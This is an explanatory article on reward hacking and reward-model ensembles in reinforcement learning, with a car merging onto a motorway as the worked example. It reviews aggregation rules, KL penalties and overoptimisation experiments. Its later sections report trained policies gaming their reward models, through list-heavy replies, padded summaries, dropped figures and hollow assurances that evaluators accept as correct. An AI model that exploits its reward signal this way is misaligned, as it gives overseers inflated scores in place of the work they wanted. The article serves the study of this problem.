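# Combining reward models and critics so that a learned policy does not depend on one flawed signal, with autonomous driving as the test case

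## Why does a learner come to rely on a flawed signal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher numbers. Designers can write down an exact score for a board game because the rules define winning, but nobody has an exact formula for good driving or for a helpful answer to a question. Designers therefore use a stand-in, called the proxy reward, for what they want, which is called the true reward. The proxy may be a hand-written score, such as average speed, or a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to score outputs. Training uses only the proxy, so a mistake in the proxy directly shapes the program's behaviour.

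One way to keep a learner from relying on a flawed signal is to combine several reward models, or other sources of judgement, in the hope that one is right where another is wrong.

### Merge or wait

A car coming down a ramp towards a busy motorway can take a rather short gap in the near lane or wait for the next one. Researchers often study this merging task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) groups it with intersections and roundabouts as situations where the future paths of vehicles conflict.

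The state is the information available to the car's computer: its own speed, the length of ramp left, and the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. The policy is the learned rule that turns a state into probabilities for each action, such as 0.25 for merging and 0.75 for waiting. The learner receives a reward after each action. In driving, this reward is usually the sum of several terms: a penalty for collisions, credit for speed or progress, a penalty for harsh acceleration, and perhaps a bonus for reaching the target lane.

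The next reward alone is a poor guide. Waiting costs almost nothing in the next second, and the bill arrives later, when the ramp runs out. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

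The policy must choose an action before the return is known, so many methods train a second network, the critic, to predict it. Suppose the critic's estimates imply a return of 6 for merging and 2 for waiting, and the policy merges with probability 0.25 and waits with probability 0.75. Its average return in this state is then 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that average, so merging has an advantage of +3 and waiting has −1, and training makes merging more likely.

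Now suppose the critic overrates waiting and scores it 10. The average becomes 9, so merging has an advantage of −3 and waiting has +1, and training shifts the policy toward waiting instead of merging. Nothing in the calculation shows that the 10 is a mistake. A learner comes to rely on a flawed signal mainly because an undeserved advantage has exactly the same effect on the policy as an earned one.

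### How the policy changes

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard algorithm here, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while and records what happens. It then uses the recorded rewards and the critic's predictions to compute an advantage for each action. Training makes several passes over the recordings, raising the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowering the probability of the others, while the critic learns to predict the observed returns more closely.

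PPO also limits how much the policy gains from a large change in one round by clipping the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a car merges with probability 0.25, the objective gives no extra credit for raising that probability past 0.30 in that round. This limit matters a lot for stability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit. But clipping only slows the policy's change, so if the advantages favor the wrong actions round after round, the policy still learns them.

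Language models often use a variant without a critic. The critic is typically another network about as large as the policy, and it has to predict a score at every word, although the reward model usually gives one only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to avoid this. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper), and the reward model scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remarks that drawing many answers to one prompt is more natural for a language model than drawing many actions from one state is in a robotics task. A driving simulator could presumably restart the same ramp scene 64 times, which is impossible on a real road.

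Dropping the critic removes one learned estimate that might be wrong, but it does not correct the reward model's errors, since an answer with an inflated score still beats its group's average.

The usual brake is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of restraint in training on human feedback as of 2026. In its common form, it subtracts from the reward

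β × log(probability under the current policy ÷ probability under a reference policy)

where β sets the strength. For the car, the reference might be a policy that imitates human drivers. If that policy waits in 10% of such scenes and the new one waits in 90%, every wait costs β × log 9, or about 2.2β. The charge is the same whether the extra waiting is wise or foolish.

The strength of this protection depends heavily on β. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. If the reward overrates waiting on the ramp by one point, the odds of waiting are therefore multiplied by exp(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a modest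 scoring error can completely determine the behaviour.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a well-documented failure in a traffic simulation. The true reward favours short average commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The trained car stops on the motorway ramp and stays there. Traffic on the motorway flows past at full speed, which raises the average speed, but the commutes of the cars stuck behind it on the ramp grow without limit.

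Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what has gone wrong. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

On the ramp, π merges and π′ parks. The proxy ranks parking higher and the true reward ranks merging higher.

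Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it rank two choices in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, since it can tie two choices that differ in true value but never reverses their order. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

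In general, though, the safe cases are rare. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action in each state times the discounted number of times the policy takes it. When two reward functions differ, a small change in behaviour can nearly always raise one return and lower the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the resulting theorem, which applies to any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. Useful imperfect proxies become possible again, under mild conditions, if the choice is restricted to a finite list of policies, but a policy with freely adjustable probabilities is much closer to the case the theorem covers.

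This standard is strict, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable does not tell us whether training will produce a good or bad policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict test from Laidlaw and colleagues, which first requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Hacking then means that the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a sign of hacking that can be seen during training, when the proxy reward rises from one step to the next while the true reward falls. Many papers call this pattern overoptimisation.

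The size of an error matters less than which behaviours it affects. Wahi notes that a proxy which adds the same constant to every score is wrong everywhere but harmless, because it changes no ranking. An error can also do damage without making the worst behaviour look best. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a middling score for a bad output can stall learning by keeping the policy near that output for a while before it reaches better ones. Learning might stall this way if a car gets steady small credit for creeping along the ramp, although the result concerns policy-gradient learning in general, not driving specifically.

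### The gold-model experiments

Measuring reward hacking requires the true reward, and asking people to judge enough outputs at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, usually cited as 2023) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

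The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this, using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, as the distance travelled. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

with a and b constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b, which larger proxies had, moves the peak further out. More preference data helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given distance. It worked like stopping early, a finding that Gao and colleagues warned could be sensitive to their settings.

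Those were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the experiment is now history, but its design has lasted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

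√min(log M, K).

The useful budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the budget means roughly squaring that number, which makes it hard to fix a reward model with more labels alone.

All of this evidence is about text. The parked car shows that a traffic policy can reach the same outcome, but we are inferring that driving policies follow the same curve before they reach it.

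### Several estimates, several objectives, several advisers

It is easy to lump together quite different arrangements under the idea of not trusting a single signal. They catch different errors.

An ensemble consists of several estimates of the same quantity. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data and varied only the random seed, which changes the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Such an ensemble can catch errors caused by the random seed. If one model overrates a tight merge and the other four do not, the aggregation rule (the formula that turns the scores into one number) can lower that merge's score. But if all five learned from the judgments of people who watched the motorway and never the ramp, they share the same error, and no disagreement between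 their scores reveals it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that ensembles reduce reward hacking when the members' errors are unbiased, and that hacking persists when the members share their errors.

With several objectives, each critic estimates something different, such as future safety, progress or comfort. Disagreement between them is normal, because an action like waiting can be both safe and slow. Separate critics can reveal a bad trade-off that a summed reward hides. A total of 2 might come from an unremarkable merge or from a dangerous one that saved a lot of time. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, criticises existing studies for collapsing several objectives into one number. However, separate critics provide no second estimate of any single objective. If the safety critic misjudges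 the speed of an approaching lorry, the comfort critic's estimate can't be used to correct the error.

Advisers bring in information from outside the reward. A language model might read a description of the scene and suggest an action, demonstrations record what human drivers did, and a safety filter blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule, such as a minimum gap. These advisers could catch a fault in the reward itself, which every reward model or critic trained on it would inherit. Human drivers do not park permanently on the ramp, so demonstrations would count against the parked car. A minimum-gap filter would stop a merge into a gap that was too short, but it would probably allow the parked car, which breaks no such rule when nothing is close to it.

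Advice from a demonstrator can also distort the reward signal it was meant to correct. The *Comprehensive Review* describes systems that combine imitation with reinforcement learning and give a manoeuvre a high reward when the demonstrator performs it, but a low one when the policy finds the same manoeuvre by exploring. This inconsistency can inflate the estimated value of the demonstrator's actions and make learning unstable.

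## How do several reward models become one cautious reward?

PPO and GRPO both need a single reward for each output, so a designer with five reward models has to pick a rule for combining their scores. That rule mostly determines how cautious the ensemble is.

Suppose five reward models score the earlier example of the car on the ramp. In this invented case, they give merging 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 and −1.0, and waiting 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.2. Four of them score merging higher than waiting, and the fifth scores it much lower. The fifth model may have learned from scenes with a fast lorry in the near lane, or it may be a bad model, and we can't tell which from the scores. The rules below come from research on language models, so the ramp example only illustrates the arithmetic.

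### The rules and what they assume

K reward models give one action the scores R₁ to R_K, with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Coste and colleagues compared the mean with two cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation σ.

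| Rule | Formula | Merging | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Median | middle score | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| WCO | lowest Rᵢ | −1.00 | 1.10 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | μ − 0.5σ² | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| UWO, λ = 2 | μ − 2σ² | −1.51 | 1.19 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | μ − σ | 0.19 | 1.14 |

The mean works well when the members' errors cancel out, but it adds no caution. As Coste and colleagues note, one member that overrates an action still raises the average, and the policy can exploit that error. If four models scored parking on the ramp at 1 and a faulty fifth scored it at 6, parking would average 2.0 and beat the merge.

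The median would score parking at 1, because it isn't affected by how extreme the highest and lowest scores are. For the same reason, the fifth model's low score for the merge has no effect, and the merge keeps a score of 2.0. The median is a sensible rule if more than half of the models are roughly right about any given action.

WCO needs only one member that does not overrate the action to protect the policy, and it has no coefficient to tune. However, a single faulty low score can steer the policy away from a good action. Adding members can only lower the minimum score that WCO uses or leave it unchanged, so a larger ensemble can make WCO more cautious even if the new members are inaccurate.

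UWO assumes instead that disagreement between the members is a sign of error. Coste and colleagues found λ = 0.5 best for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In the ramp example, any λ above about 0.14 ranks waiting first. But UWO sets no lower limit on the score, and at λ = 2 it gives merging −1.51, which is lower than the score from any of the five models.

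Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance also penalizes disagreement, but it penalizes large disagreements less heavily. The standard deviation also has the same units as the scores. If every score doubles, the mean and the standard deviation double too, but the variance quadruples, so a variance weight λ tuned for one set of reward models may be badly wrong for another.

In four of the six rows in the table, the car waits. Waiting is good if the fifth model is right about the merge; otherwise, the car misses a gap.

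### Scores need a common zero

The table takes for granted that a score of 1.2 means the same thing in every model. Reward models usually don't work this way. They learn from comparisons, in which a person looks at two answers and picks the better one. Training then assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which answer a beats answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

A reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between its scores. The fifth model scores waiting 2.2 points above merging, so it predicts that people will prefer waiting about 90% of the time. If we add 10 to both scores, giving 9.0 for merging and 11.2 for waiting, neither the prediction nor the training loss changes. Every model has a free constant like this for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if the members have different constants, the minimum and median of their scores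 are meaningless.

In the ramp example, the shift raises the lowest score for merging to 1.8 while the lowest for waiting stays at 1.1, so WCO now puts merging first. UWO with λ = 0.5 also switches to merging, which scores −0.53 against −4.80 for waiting. Both methods change their choice even though each of the five models ranks the two actions as before. The median keeps its ranking under this shift, but it would not if we moved two of the other models far up and two far down, leaving the fifth model's scores in the middle. The mean still puts merging ahead by 0.2, since a constant added to both actions' scores cancels.

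To remove the free constant, Eisenstein and colleagues add a regulariser, an extra term in training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. As a loss to be minimised, it reads

preference loss + η × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

with a small positive η. (The formula in *Helping or Herding?* adds this term to an objective that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero. The version here has the sign that does the job.) *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Without it, arbitrary constants inflate the standard deviation and look like real disagreement.

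Reward models trained on ratings of single outputs, such as whether one text is toxic, do not need to be adjusted to share a zero point. Driving reward models would presumably share one too if people rated individual merging maneuvers on a fixed scale.

How the scores are centred can change which action UWO ranks first. Suppose the regulariser made each model's two scores for this scene sum to zero. The fifth model would then give merging −1.1 and waiting +1.1, and the first would give +0.4 and −0.4. The variance would be the same for both actions, so UWO would subtract the same amount from each and rank merging first again, whatever the value of λ. WCO would still choose waiting. This is an extreme case, since a language model can write a great many answers to one prompt and the training pairs cover only a few of them.

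The gaps between a model's scores must also be the right size. An overconfident model exaggerates them and so has too much influence on the average. Researchers test for this by checking calibration. Among comparisons where a model gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, that answer should win about 70% of the time. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to training labels that record a near tie and a landslide alike as a win. It suggests keeping the annotators' degree of confidence and training with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a predicted probability and the label.

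### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in June 2026 that the mean, WCO and UWO rules all follow from one formula.

They start by treating the reward of an action as uncertain, with a probability distribution p over its possible values. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/K. Now imagine an adversary who wants the action to look bad and may replace p with another distribution Q. Moving away from p costs the adversary β times the KL divergence from p to Q. The cautious reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

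r̃ = the minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p) }

where E_Q[r] is the average reward under Q. To find the minimum, write qᵢ for the probability that the adversary gives to score Rᵢ and pᵢ for the original 1/K. The probabilities must sum to 1, which brings in a constant ν, a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero gives

Rᵢ + β(log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1) − ν = 0,

and solving for qᵢ gives

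qᵢ = pᵢ × exp(−Rᵢ/β) / C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary therefore tilts the distribution towards low scores, exponentially. Putting this answer back into the cost, the KL divergence comes out as −E_Q[r]/β − log C. Multiplied by β and added to E_Q[r], it cancels the average reward completely, and what remains is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

For the merge at β = 1, the tilt raises the fifth model's share from 20% to about 83%. This lowers the average score to −0.50, and the adversary's penalty for changing the shares adds back 0.93, for a total of about 0.43. Waiting keeps almost all of its 1.20 score because its five scores are so close together that the tilt has almost no effect.

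The familiar rules appear as β changes. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move, Q stays at p, and r̃ becomes the mean. At β = 10 the merge already scores 1.32, close to its mean of 1.40. When β shrinks towards zero, moving costs nothing and all the probability goes to the worst score. To see that this limit is exactly WCO, take the lowest score R_min outside the logarithm:

r̃ = R_min − β log( (1/K) × Σ exp(−(Rᵢ − R_min)/β) ).

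As β approaches zero, every term in the sum vanishes except those for members at the minimum, so the logarithm approaches a constant and its product with β goes to zero. The merge scores −0.84 at β = 0.1 and −1.0 in the limit. The car merges if β is above about 4 and waits if it is below.

UWO comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here κ₃ measures how lopsided the distribution is, and it is negative when the long tail is on the low side. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, κ₃ and all later terms are zero, which leaves UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

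Our five merge scores are far from Gaussian, with four close together and one far below. At β = 1 the matching UWO coefficient is 0.5, and UWO gives 0.67 while the exact formula gives 0.43. At β = 0.25 the matching coefficient is 2, and UWO gives −1.51 while the exact formula gives −0.60. UWO can therefore be too lenient at one setting and far too harsh at another. Hahami and colleagues stress the harshness, because UWO can give a value below the ensemble's lowest score, which no reweighting of the scores could do.

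Hahami and colleagues propose setting λ from the KL penalty, which leaves one less number to tune, but there is some reason to doubt this approach. One β limits the adversary and the other keeps the policy near its reference, and they say they equate the two for simplicity. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their PPO runs. The formula would turn that into λ = 50, a hundred times the value they preferred for best-of-n sampling.

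Probability theory alone does not require caution either. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version without an adversary, in which an action's probability of counting as a success grows exponentially with its reward, and the uncertainty is averaged out. This gives the same expression with the signs reversed, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which rises with uncertainty. The merge would score about 1.80 at β = 1. Designers add caution because they expect training to steer the policy toward any errors in the reward model.

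Five models are also too few to estimate variance precisely. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance estimated from K members has a relative error of about √(2/(K − 1)), assuming roughly Gaussian scores. That is 71% for five members and 47% for ten, and getting it down to 10% would take about 200. With λ = 0.5, UWO subtracts 0.73 from the merge's score, but training the five models with different random seeds could easily have made that 0.2 or 1.2. With so few models, the definition of variance also matters. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared distances by K, as in the table, while Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1, which lowers the merge's UWO score from 0.67 to 0.49.

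Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because lopsidedness is even harder than variance to estimate from a few scores. The exact formula is also very sensitive to a single low score when β is small. This is a fair concern, but the low score may be the warning that the designer built the ensemble to catch.

### Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

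A larger ensemble would help, but Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that the memory and compute needed to run one grow in proportion to the number of models, which is a serious burden when each is a large language model. Driving reward models can be much smaller, so a full ensemble may be more practical there.

An ensemble needs far fewer parameters if its members share most of the network. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes an ensemble whose members share one large network and differ only in the final layer, which produces the score. If the shared network has M parameters and each final layer has L, k members need M + kL parameters, compared with k(M + L) for k separate models. The weakness of this design is that every member scores an input from the same features.

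Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the ensemble members differ more. It freezes the pre-trained network's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a thin dimension of 8, the correction has about 65,500 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% of the full matrix's 16.8 million. Each member needs only its own corrections on top of the shared frozen network.

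The members of a LoRA ensemble tend to come out too similar. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that plain LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, so they added a training term that rewards the members for learning different corrections. They then subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the reward, measured against the average seen so far. They also keep the KL penalty, but argue that it is weak where it is needed. If the reference policy merges into a certain gap 30% of the time and the current policy does so 10% of the time, the logarithm in the penalty is negative. A bad merge there then earns a small bonus from the KL term, though the uncertainty penalty can still lower its reward.

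In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train each LoRA member on a separate part of the preference data. They skip the reward model, so each member is a policy. The combined policy favours an answer only as much as the least favourable member does, which is WCO applied to adjusted probabilities. Generating an answer takes longer when the members disagree, because the system keeps drawing candidates until one passes. Coste and colleagues had rejected splitting the data, arguing that reward models trained on less of it perform worse. Splitting makes the members more independent but less accurate, and whether it works better than sharing the data probably depends on how much data there is.

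A Bayesian last layer does without separate members. The network turns an answer into a list of features z, and a single set of weights θ turns the features into a score, θ·z. Instead of one best θ, the method keeps a Gaussian distribution over all the values of θ that fit the data reasonably well. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a score is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where the matrix H adds up, over all the training comparisons, how far apart the two answers were in each direction of the feature space. Suppose H is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. An answer that lies one unit along the well-covered direction has an uncertainty of 0.1, and an answer one unit along the other has an uncertainty of 1. On the ramp, a merge with features that hardly varied in the training comparisons would get a wide margin of error, without any second model to disagree.

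In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to LoRA weights throughout the network. They first train one reward model as usual. They then use a Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as each weight moves away from its best value and treats weights that can move with little effect on the fit as uncertain. This gives every answer a Gaussian reward, so the formula μ − σ²/(2β) applies without dropping any terms.

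*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles, a Bayesian last layer and a method that randomly switches off features, and found that none was consistently best. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained to score answers, and did worse than the LoRA ensemble when it had not. The comparison measured only the quality of the uncertainty estimates and did not train a policy on them.

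Ramé and colleagues average the models' weights instead of their scores. They train several reward models from the same pre-trained network, with different data orders and settings, then average each weight across the models to get a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Averaging weights generally fails for networks trained separately from scratch, but it works here because the shared starting point keeps the models close enough together that the merged model is at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies. However, the merged model gives only one score, so there is no minimum to take or variance to subtract.

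AdvPO brings back the adversary, this time acting on the last layer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the features fixed and let the adversary choose the final weights from a region around the trained ones. The region is wide in directions that the training data covered poorly. Training then maximises

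θ·g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

minus the usual KL penalty. Here g is the average of the features of the policy's answers minus the average for a set of acceptable reference answers, M summarises the features in the training data, and b sets the size of the region. If the policy's answers look like the reference answers on average, g is zero and so is the charge for uncertainty.

Unlike in WCO and UWO, the adversary must choose one set of weights for all answers at once. Suppose merging has a value of +1 on some poorly understood feature and waiting has −1. A rule that treats each action separately penalises both. Lowering the weight on that feature makes merging look worse but waiting look better, so a single adversary can't use it to penalise both. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is less pessimistic than penalties on individual answers for a similar reason. However, their bound on the reward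 model's error assumes an infinitely wide network. The adversary can also only reweight features that already exist, so it can't account for the speed of an approaching lorry if the network never encoded it.

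## How much do reward-model ensembles reduce reward hacking?

A worked example with five invented scores can't show whether a cautious rule still helps after a policy has trained against it for thousands of steps. Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2023 and found that ensembles could almost eliminate reward hacking. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but had no effect on several hacks. Most of the newer training runs are closer to the second result. All of these experiments used language models, so applying their results to driving is an inference.

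### Five reward models and a gold judge

Coste and colleagues reused Gao and colleagues' design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, which compared pairs of answers to about 46,000 instructions. They trained small proxy models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on these comparisons and used them to guide a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, so the researchers also made a second data set with a quarter of the labels flipped.

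The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 12,500. Choosing answers by the ensemble's score instead of a single model's raised their gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages deserve some caution because they depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point. The gold score never started to fall as n grew under WCO or UWO, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

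PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced the fall in the gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it, with almost no loss in final performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2), which also held back useful learning. In the earlier example of a car that waits nine times as often as its reference policy, the penalty for each wait would be about 0.44 with β = 0.2 and 0.02 with β = 0.01.

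With noisy labels, the five reward models disagreed more as training went on. The variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained on UWO with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was apparently drifting towards answers that some of the reward models overrated. Going from three reward models to four helped noticeably, and adding a fifth helped little.

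### Human preferences and the hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human judgements instead of a gold model's labels for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. Their third task was to write summaries factually consistent with a news article.

Coste's five reward models all started from the same pre-trained network. To test whether that matters, the Google team pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. The team fine-tuned each network five times per task, with different seeds, to get 25 reward models for every task and size. From these they could build ensembles whose members had different pre-training seeds, or ensembles like Coste's, whose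 members differed only in fine-tuning.

The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they matched the human choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pre-training runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which answers a reward model will push a policy towards.

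For best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, the win rate is how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy. It was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90% with an ensemble of pre-training seeds. Compared with the single model, the pre-training ensemble reduced lost comparisons by about a third, and the fine-tuning ensemble, which takes less compute to train, reduced them by about a seventh. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best rule for combining them. Taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules, although it slightly beat the mean with the smaller reward models on this task.

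Training five driving reward models from scratch may be realistic, but we can't tell from these experiments whether different seeds would make the models differ in useful ways.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did, and during it the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while training appeared to be going well. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tuning ensembles, and with pre-training ensembles only when their members were the smallest size. However, the larger model had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble, so it could easily miss the same flaws. Comparisons of the answers by a separate language model, PaLM 2, revealed more reward hacking.

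They then looked at what the policies were actually writing:

- On the dialogue task, the share of replies in list format rose to roughly 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers. A summary with no figures in it can't get a figure wrong.

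The ensemble gave higher scores to all of these habits because its members did. If each of five reward models gives one extra point to an answer written as a list, the mean and the minimum both rise by one and the variance doesn't change, so neither WCO nor UWO removes the extra point. On the factual task, even the pre-training ensemble was little better than a single reward model, probably because every member rewarded the same simple trick.

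The list result also suggests that checking the training data for bias can miss this kind of error. Annotators had shown no visible preference for lists, but the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the policy began to write replies unlike those in the data.

### Why the two papers disagree

The two results probably differ because the experiments measured errors against different standards. Greater variety in the ensemble doesn't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind, in which all five members share one pre-trained network. In their experiment, the gold model both wrote the labels and judged the result, so if it overvalued lists, a policy that wrote more lists would have scored well. The experiment could reveal only errors from flipped labels, small proxies and limited data, many of which vary from one training run to the next. Eisenstein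 and colleagues used human labels and an outside judge, so they could also detect errors that every member made. This fits the theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on shared errors.

The length of training may matter too. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps (6,000 for the largest proxies) and recorded the gold score along the way. The Google team trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, roughly until it stopped changing, which gives a slow-growing hack more time to develop. They also checked the text for particular habits and found that half the replies had become lists, which the gold score alone would not have shown.

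The first result shows that an ensemble can remove a lot of erratic error. This is compatible with the second, which shows that human preference data leaves plenty of systematic error.

### Evaluators from four model families

Ensemble members with different pre-training seeds still share an architecture and a source of training text. Language models from different developers should differ more. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of such models on grade-school maths problems, where the true answers are known, so no gold model is needed to stand in for them.

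The method, RLME, needs no trained reward model. A language model writes a solution, and an evaluator model reads it together with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes". With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model evaluating its own solutions, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching a comparison run that used the true answers as the reward.

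Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy levelled off. Accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions were full of empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

The ensemble test averaged the rewards from the Qwen3 model in training and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the late collapse. The policy found formulaic solutions that most of the four models rewarded even though the answers were wrong.

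Averaging is the least cautious rule, but it may not explain the failure, because averaging logarithms already lowers the combined score quite a lot when one evaluator dissents. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain average is about 75%, while averaging the logarithms gives about 31%. WCO would be stricter still and might have worked if one evaluator had kept rejecting the fake solutions, but Rentschler and Roberts did not test it. One of the four evaluators was also the policy itself, so the panel was somewhat less independent than it sounds.

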